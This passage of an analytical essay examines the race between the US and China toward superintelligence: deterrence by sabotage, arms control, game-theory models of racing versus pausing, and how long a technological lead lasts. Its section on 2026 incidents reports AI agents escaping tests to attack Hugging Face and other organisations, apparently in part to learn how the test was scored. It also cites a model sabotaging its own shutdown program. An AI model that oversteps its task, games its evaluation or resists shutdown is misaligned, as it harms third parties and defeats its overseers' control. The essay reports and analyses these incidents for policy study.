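Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a government that wants to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They would rather countries shared safety research, since no state would gain from a rival's loss of control over superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about the locks on American nuclear weapons.

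A state might not need full control to benefit from less powerful AI, just as the coalition in Iraq benefited from the Patriot despite its friendly fire. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave it intact. An AI cyberweapon that could suddenly disable a rival's power grid would provide subnuclear dominance. Its owner might gain a great deal even if it sometimes hit the wrong target, as long as people could still switch it off.

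The Manhattan Trap doesn't rule out such gains. Losing control of an AI is certain to threaten the survival of the state that built it only if the AI can overwhelm the forces trying to contain it. Katzke and Futerman accept this limit, since they say the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But a state may not know in advance which of its systems it will still be able to stop.

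### The incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, developers lost operational control of AI systems far less capable than superintelligence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

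OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

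The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in a simulation when it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

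These cases are strong evidence that control is not assured. Leading developers had strong reasons to keep their agents inside the tests but failed to do so. The AISI result also suggests that a more capable model may not be easier to keep within its instructions, though a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already taking a hacking test, and METR judged that they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. That aim is far more limited than taking over the world. People also regained control, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. A superintelligence might break rules in the same way with far worse results, or engineers might use these early failures to prevent later ones.

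The delay in July may matter more than the attack itself. OpenAI discovered who was responsible nine days after the attack began. These agents did limited damage in that time, but a rapidly self-improving system might be beyond anyone's control by then.

### The temptation to attack first

A rival might try to stop a superintelligence project before it finished. Katzke and Futerman think China could choose cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about an AI race in which trailing states regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

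Rendall and colleagues are less sure. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over a rival's seemingly harmless computers. The history of nuclear weapons supports their doubts. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. It did, however, risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Competition over AI could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because factories there make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

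Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than what it can do. In another chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller points out that a government might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if no such strike was possible. So even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a war could still start because leaders in Beijing or Washington believed otherwise.

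Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that a faster race could be safer. She says the greatest danger comes from a long period in which neither side knows what the other's AI can do, and a quick, open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, since companies and countries already cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which seems hard to expect from a state that thinks it is competing for world domination.

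### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could always retaliate.

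States would watch each other's AI projects. If one made a bid for dominance, its rivals would first try covert measures, such as cyberattacks that spoil the training of its models. If those failed, they could escalate, eventually to bombing data centres. Since every state would know this, none would make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues believe something like this already exists, and want states to make it more stable by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting other states see what happens inside them.

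They use the same reasoning against a new Manhattan Project. Satellites could easily spot a compound in the American desert, and many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would not wait to see whether the project ended in American domination or in a loss of control, because either would threaten its survival. A state might therefore sabotage a rival's project to protect itself from the rival's accident.

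The analogy with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses. A country knows when a missile has hit it and can then retaliate, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI before that AI becomes too powerful to stop. It therefore needs to know how close the project is to that point, and AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missiles are to count. It may wait until sabotage no longer works, or start a war by attacking a data centre that posed no such threat.

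Sabotage might also fail. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would work. They also expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so threatening a few data centres would no longer be enough to stop it. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's territory may not be believable until the danger from AI is obvious.

Mueller points out that a country can't deter covert sabotage by threatening to retaliate if it can't tell who did it. Danzig's worry about accidents that look like attacks applies here too, since a country might mistake damage by escaped AI agents for sabotage.

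These objections make sabotage a poor guarantee against a bid for dominance, but sabotage doesn't have to work every time to make racing less attractive. A government that expects interference can't count on the undisturbed lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use to work on safety.

### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman warn that even if a state avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence, its own political system might not survive. A company, president or security agency that controlled a system stronger than any foreign army would also be stronger than its own country's courts, legislature and police, and might be able to carry out a coup. Racing would make this more likely because the project would have to be fast and secret, with little oversight.

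The argument is strong against people who want to race to protect democracy. It doesn't show that a state would lose competitive advantage, because a dictatorship with superintelligence could still dominate its rivals. An authoritarian government may also find the argument less worrying, although it has its own reasons to fear whoever controls the superintelligence.

One objection is that several companies with similar AI could keep each other in check. But rivals abroad might then be able to obtain similar AI too, and no one would have the monopoly that makes the race seem worthwhile. Fearon also sees little sense in racing for godlike powers, because nobody could make a government with such powers answer reliably to its citizens.

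### Whether China would cheat

The obvious alternative to racing is an agreement to hold back, but Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would break it. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, appeared in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty on American companies while the Chinese Communist Party lets its own companies ignore it. They also argue that China would gain from any rule that slowed the leader, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They compare such a treaty to the limits Germany evaded after the First World War and the arms agreements the Soviet Union violated.

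They consider verification almost impossible. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. (According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of the article that contains this argument.) They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips.

This is a strong argument against a general AI treaty, which Katzke and Futerman also expect to fail. They propose banning only superintelligence projects. With present methods, such a project would need the largest data centres, which are visible from satellites. Neither country's economy depends on superintelligence yet, so a ban would not disrupt existing businesses. Katzke and Futerman concede that the ban would become harder to enforce if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites or needed much less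 computing power.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with the sceptics, since they think countries will break any treaty that lacks verification and the threat of force. But verification doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example, the United States faced a 10 per cent risk if it built superintelligence and a 20 per cent risk if it held back. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 9 per cent would make holding back safer, even though China might still cheat.

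Dodge and Hochberg also say little about what would happen to a country that cheated and then lost control. Yet they cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which an OpenAI model, o3, sabotaged a program meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg take such results as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading, but the results are also a reason to doubt that the fastest developer, American or Chinese, would control what it had built.

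## What game theory says about racing when control may be lost

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any AI treaty, whereas Katzke and Futerman think China and the United States would both keep a treaty if each could verify the other's compliance. They disagree partly about what a state would gain by racing while its rival held back. Game theorists study choices like whether to race, where each side's result depends on what the other does. They can work out how dangerous superintelligence would have to be for holding back to serve a state's own interests, though not how dangerous it actually is.

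### Two dilemmas

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the best-known game of this kind in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it the prisoner's dilemma. In the game, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, even though both would do better if both kept quiet.

Two states deciding whether to race might face the same problem. In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's outcome is listed first.

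| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the rival does. A promise to hold back is unreliable because either state would gain by breaking it.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
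|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each state prefers joint restraint to racing alone. If both hold back, neither can gain by switching alone. But the same is true if both race, so a state that expects its rival to race will race too.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when each game applies. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss from the extra danger. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 90 per cent, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, its expected gain from doing so is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 4 and a trust dilemma if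 it is above 4.

In this model, a country's best reply to a racing rival is to race, however much harm a loss of control would do. The rival's racing already exposes both countries to that danger, so joining in doesn't increase it and improves the country's own chance of coming first.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, weighs the benefit of winning against the harm of a catastrophe. If the two are equal, the game becomes a trust dilemma once a state that races has more than a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

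These figures don't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, even though fear of losing is the usual reason for racing. In the post's model, nobody builds superintelligence if both states pause, so a state that pauses along with its rival can't lose. If a pause only slowed development, one state would still win eventually, and the figures would depend on how bad losing would be.

### Trading safety for speed

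A state can also take some precautions and skip others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one. Success, meaning a win without a disaster, is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

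If the maximum capability is 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins a crowded race.

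Less intuitively, teams that know more about where they stand can make a race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and capability matters little.

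In all three columns the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions. Cutting precautions makes a disaster more likely. In this model a laggard never gains the lead by being reckless, though it can frighten the leader into being reckless too.

### Luck, and knowledge of a rival

That result depends on the state with the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. A race is "decisive" in this model if a small lead makes victory much more likely. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 62 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 5, and about 88 per cent of the time at 20.

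More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities. They may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut precautions to win. In the main simulation, where enmity is high, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. So Armstrong and colleagues were right that knowing too much is dangerous, but mainly in races where luck plays little part.

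Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its real capabilities. Yet the United States kept building after it learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. This fits poorly with the idea that a state relaxes once it knows its rival is far behind.

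The history of the atomic bomb fits better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and the British were much more confident that a bomb would work, and American spending rose sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the race had become more decisive. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have been reason enough to spend more and publish less.

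They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too, for example through failed tests. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. When a democracy that cares a lot about disasters races a dictatorship that cares less, it also takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy, because its own care doesn't fully protect it from its rival's carelessness.

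### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In both of these models, a disaster is no worse than a rival's success when enmity is at its highest. But a government might well think human extinction far worse than losing even to its bitterest enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, allow for this. Each of two states either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, so a pause in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban. Four quantities affect the choice:

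- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1;
- technological uncertainty, which determines how far luck can outweigh a lead in capability.

The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused. Roussel and colleagues find four situations, depending on the values of the four quantities.

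| Situation | What happens | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause | *C* is very high |
| Trust | Each state pauses if it expects the other to | *C* is fairly high |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader is far ahead and *C* is moderate |
| Preemption | Both states race | *C* is low, especially if the states are close |

### A worked example

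In a simpler version of this game, two equally capable states, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. The numbers are hypothetical, except for the 15 per cent. If both race or both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90 per cent chance. A safe win is worth 1, a loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states.

Take *W* = 1 first, so a loss is worth 0. A's expected results are:

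- **Both pause:** A wins half the time, safely, which is worth 0.5.
- **Only A races:** A wins 90 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent of those wins are safe. The result is 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.765 − 0.135*C*.
- **Only B races:** A wins 10 per cent of the time, safely. B wins the other 90 per cent and causes a catastrophe in 15 per cent of those cases. The result is 0.1 − 0.135*C*.
- **Both race:** A wins half the time, and whoever wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The result is 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* = 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

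| A's expected result | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| A races | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If B pauses, A should pause when 0.5 is greater than 0.765 − 0.135*C*. That happens when *C* is above 0.265 / 0.135, or about 2. If B races, A should pause when 0.1 − 0.135*C* is greater than 0.425 − 0.15*C*, which happens when *C* is above 0.325 / 0.015, or about 22.

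If a catastrophe is less than about twice as bad as a safe win is good, racing is the dominant strategy and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is between about 2 and 22 times as bad, they are in a trust dilemma. If it is more than 22 times as bad, pausing is the dominant strategy.

The upper threshold is so high because A can do little to prevent a catastrophe once B is racing. Pausing would lower the chance of a catastrophe only from 15 per cent to 13.5 per cent, and A would give up most of its chance of winning.

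If *W* is 0.7, a loss is worth 0.3, so A has less to fear from losing. The thresholds fall to about 1.1 and 15. This supports Roussel and colleagues' claim that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier.

Now suppose *W* is 1 again, but a catastrophe hurts only the state that caused it. The other state gets 0, as it would from an ordinary loss. If only B races, A has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so its result is 0.1. If both race, A suffers only from its own catastrophes, so its result is 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.425 − 0.075*C*. A should pause when *C* is above 0.325 / 0.075, or about 4.3, whereas the earlier threshold was 22.

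The lower threshold stays at about 2, because a state racing alone was already the only one that could cause a catastrophe. The upper threshold falls because a reckless rival no longer endangers the careful state, so A can now remove all of its 7.5 per cent risk by pausing. If B's catastrophe also put A in the winner's position, the upper threshold would fall further, to about 3.5.

A state therefore has a much stronger reason to be careful on its own when losing control would harm only itself than when it would harm other states too. A crash of the V-22 Osprey harmed only the United States, which could avoid that harm by testing the aircraft properly, whatever its rivals did. Testing its own systems would not protect it from a superintelligence that escaped in China.

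### A leader far ahead

Subversion can't arise between two equal states, so suppose that A is far ahead and would win 95 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused. In the example above, racing alone improved a state's odds of winning ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1. If the trailing state races alone and its odds also improve ninefold, from 1:19 to 9:19, its chance of winning rises from 5 to 32 per cent.

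With *W* = 1 and a shared catastrophe, the laggard gains by racing against a paused leader as long as *C* is below about 4.6. The leader does better by pausing, even if the laggard races, when *C* is above about 1.3. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Pausing makes the leader much less likely to win, but it still wins 68 per cent of the time, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 5 per cent.

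A laggard may not always take such a gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier analysis of risky technology races, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. How well these results apply to the United States and China depends partly on how far behind China is, and estimates differ.

### How much trust is enough

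In a trust dilemma, pausing can be a state's better bet even if it isn't certain that its rival will pause. In the earlier example of equal states, with *W* = 1, a shared catastrophe and *C* = 5, pausing instead of racing gains A 0.41 if B pauses and loses it 0.25 if B races. Pausing is therefore the better bet if A thinks the chance that B will pause is above 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.41), or about 38 per cent.

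The required confidence that B will pause falls quickly as a catastrophe gets worse, from about 67 per cent if *C* is 3 to about 14 per cent if *C* is 10. If *C* is below 2, A would race even if it were certain that B would pause.

### Choosing more than once

In the games so far, states choose only once. Real governments can change their minds, which gives each a way to punish a rival that races. Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and the game ends when it does. Until then, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress.

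Cooperation is easier in this version if careful development brings larger benefits before AGI arrives and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose that racing alone would bring a net gain of 1 when AGI arrived. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country will stay careful as long as care brings it at least 0.11 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the required advantage rises to 1. States may therefore find an agreement harder to keep as AGI seems closer, which is when they need it most.

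The threat of punishment weakens for the same reason. A state can punish cheating by racing in the next round, but there may be no next round if AGI arrives first. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that governments are not behaving as standard investment theory predicts, which is that people will delay an investment when its results are very uncertain. The United States and China are speeding up their spending on AI while acknowledging that it could lead to a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a game of preemption, in which a country that waits risks letting its rival move first.

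### How far to trust the numbers

The thresholds in the worked example change a lot with its assumptions. In each row below, *W* is 1, the states are equal and the catastrophe is shared.

| Assumption | Racing is dominant if *C* is below | Pausing is dominant if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.0 | 22 |
| A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 5% of the time, not 15% | 7.9 | 75 |
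| A winner that paused still causes one 5% of the time | 3.2 | 33 |
| A lone racer wins 70% of the time, not 90% | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The last row matters most, because the advantage of racing alone is also hard to measure. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that advantage depends on technological uncertainty. A lone racer wins about 82 per cent of the time in their more certain case and 68 per cent in their less certain one. For equal states and *W* = 1, their formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9 in the first case and 0.8 and 2.2 in the second. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is a long way off and might not work has much less reason to race.

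The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers. Among more than 2,700 of them, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. But the surveys covered advanced AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of how much more dangerous it would be if states raced. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

*C* is even harder to estimate. A government may think foreign domination is as bad as human extinction, as the United States does in the example from Katzke and Futerman. In that case *C* is 0 when *W* is 1, and racing is the dominant strategy. Someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than coming second could argue that rational states should always pause. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might have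 a strong personal reason to build it quickly.

A government that sees little risk can start a race that the other would rather avoid, because each state acts on its own estimate of *C*, accurate or not. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks in the same way, but they may not. In the original example, suppose that A thinks *C* is 5 and B thinks it is 1. B will race whatever A does. A would like a joint pause, but since 5 is well below 22, it races too once it realises what B will do.

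Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence is mixed, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and most of the polls surveyed Americans, which makes them weak evidence of what Beijing thinks. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but it is a reason to check the paper's more optimistic reading of events against other evidence.

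All these models also treat a state as one person with one set of aims. But as Roussel and colleagues note, an American president's party also wants to win the next election. If the party could claim credit for winning the race before the vote and leave the danger to a later government, it might race even if a pause were better for the country.

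## How long a lead lasts and what slowing down costs

A state that loses operational control of a technology can stop using it until engineers fix the fault, but its rivals may catch up in the meantime. De Havilland lost its whole lead in jet airliners while it found and fixed what was wrong with the Comet. How long a state can pause without losing its lead depends largely on exclusivity, its ability to keep the technology from rivals. If rivals need ten years to build their own version, a two-year pause leaves most of the lead intact. If they can steal it within a month, the state's lead gives it no time to work on safety, but the state also gains little by rushing.

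### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and remained the only country with one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. During that time it slowed its production of plutonium, which came from three reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Radiation was making the graphite in the reactor cores swell, and engineers feared that the swelling would ruin all three reactors before anyone understood it. In March 1946 they shut down the oldest reactor to keep it in reserve, and they didn't restart it until mid-1948. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, but no rival had any, so it could produce less plutonium without losing its lead.

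American officials thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had suggested it might take the Soviets 20 years.

Spies account for part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so without it the monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four.

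The spies couldn't supply uranium, which the Soviet Union was very short of in 1945, or the reactors that turn it into plutonium. The first Soviet production reactor started up only in June 1948. Soviet physicists also had to check the stolen information, and they were good enough to have eventually built a bomb without it. In 1951 they tested a lighter bomb of their own design that was about twice as powerful as their copy of the American one.

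### When stolen plans are not enough

Modern weapons are much harder to copy than older ones, according to the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (2019). They compare two attempts to copy a leading country's best weapon. Britain put the battleship *Dreadnought* into service in December 1906, and Germany had an equivalent within about three years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's closest counterpart, the J-20, followed only in 2017, although Chinese hackers had stolen a great deal of data on American stealth aircraft. Gilli and Gilli still judged the J-20 inferior, partly because China was still struggling to make good enough engines.

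"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" attributes the difficulty of copying advanced weapons to their complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s, and the F-22 also runs on some 1.7 million lines of software. Much of what engineers know about making all this work together comes from building earlier aircraft and isn't written down, so a rival can't get it by stealing files.

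Two cases can't prove a general rule, and China has since built hundreds of J-20s and fitted them with Chinese engines. It also doesn't need an exact copy of the F-22 to threaten American aircraft near its own coast. Still, a delay of more than a decade after a large theft is good evidence that a country can keep its lead even when a rival steals its data.

The argument applies better to AI chips than to AI models. Making advanced chips takes extremely complex machines and years of practice. A trained model is a file, so someone who stole it would have a complete, working product and would need only enough chips to run it. Those chips are scarce, as plutonium was for anyone who stole the design of the atomic bomb. Building the next version of the model would still take skill.

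### How far behind China is

Most estimates of the American lead in AI measure how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to reach today's American level. A government considering a pause needs to know the forward-looking gap, but estimating it requires a forecast of Chinese progress.

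Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a capabilities index. American developers have built every model at the top of the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. For example, a Qwen3 model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.3, slightly above the 144.0 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from four months earlier. But the margin of error on the Qwen3 score runs from 141.9 to 148.4, so the true lag could have been much longer, or there might have been none.

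Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters secret. Its *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index. That is three months shorter than China's lag, but the two figures compare different groups of models, since some open-weight models are American or European and some Chinese models are closed. The method also favours open models, because it counts one as having caught up if there is at least a 5 per cent chance that it is better than the closed model. If the open model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

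In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, put China six to seven months behind the United States. It suggested that the real American lead is probably about two months longer, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

Governments have made their own estimates of the gap in hacking skills. Moonshot AI claims its Kimi K3 model is comparable to the best American ones, but a joint American and British assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had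 been six to ten months for most of 2025.

Chinese commentators often prefer to measure the lead by performance instead of time. The state newspaper Global Times, in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cites a Stanford University report that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models was only 2.7 per cent. This can be consistent with a lead of months, because if the leading models all score close to the maximum on a test, the one that is behind may lose by only a few points.

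### How Chinese developers follow American ones

American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that this should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which would explain why China is only half as far behind as its lack of chips would suggest.

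To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The answers reflect abilities that the rival spent heavily to develop, and the developer can target a particular skill by choosing the prompts, as CNAS (2026) explains. Many companies legitimately distil their own models, but American companies object when a competitor distils theirs without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Fudan University (2026), and by September it was accusing Alibaba of collecting 151 million.

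A large number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, because a laboratory can gain a lot in an area where it has no good training methods of its own, but much distillation is routine data cleaning. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models because of it. The Institute for Progress also had little evidence, and relied partly on experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1 model.

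American companies now make distillation harder by hiding the reasoning their models go through before answering. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Programming is harder to protect. When Claude writes software, it takes many of its actions on the user's computer, where the user can record them. A Chinese company can then run the code to see whether it works and train its model on the successful examples, without seeing the hidden reasoning.

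Ideas also spread without anyone copying outputs. Researchers publish, gossip and change jobs, and news that one laboratory has succeeded encourages others to try. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first. Hiroshima likewise showed everyone that an atomic bomb was possible. ChinaTalk notes that followers can also often buy specialised training data for much less than the leaders paid a few months earlier.

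Smuggled and rented chips can also help followers catch up. According to The Straits Times, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with helping to send advanced Nvidia chips to China, which he denies. The White House says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. A spy could also steal a finished model, which would close the whole gap at once, at least until the leader built something better.

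### What a pause would cost

If American developers stopped improving their models and China carried on at its usual speed, the United States would lose a month of its lead for every month it paused. But some Chinese progress comes from following American work, and there would be less to follow. Suppose the lead is *L* months, the pause lasts *P* months and a share *d* of Chinese progress depends on new American work. The remaining lead is then

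*L* − *P*(1 − *d*).

With a lead of 6.5 months, a six-month pause has these effects:

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American work | Lead left after six months | Length of pause that would use up the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 3.5 months | 13 months |
| Three-quarters | 5 months | 26 months |

No one has directly measured the share of China's progress that comes from distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers half of a 13-month lead, but that estimate is about how far behind China is, not how fast it is progressing. Whether distillation also accounts for half of China's rate of progress depends on what happens as China gets closer.

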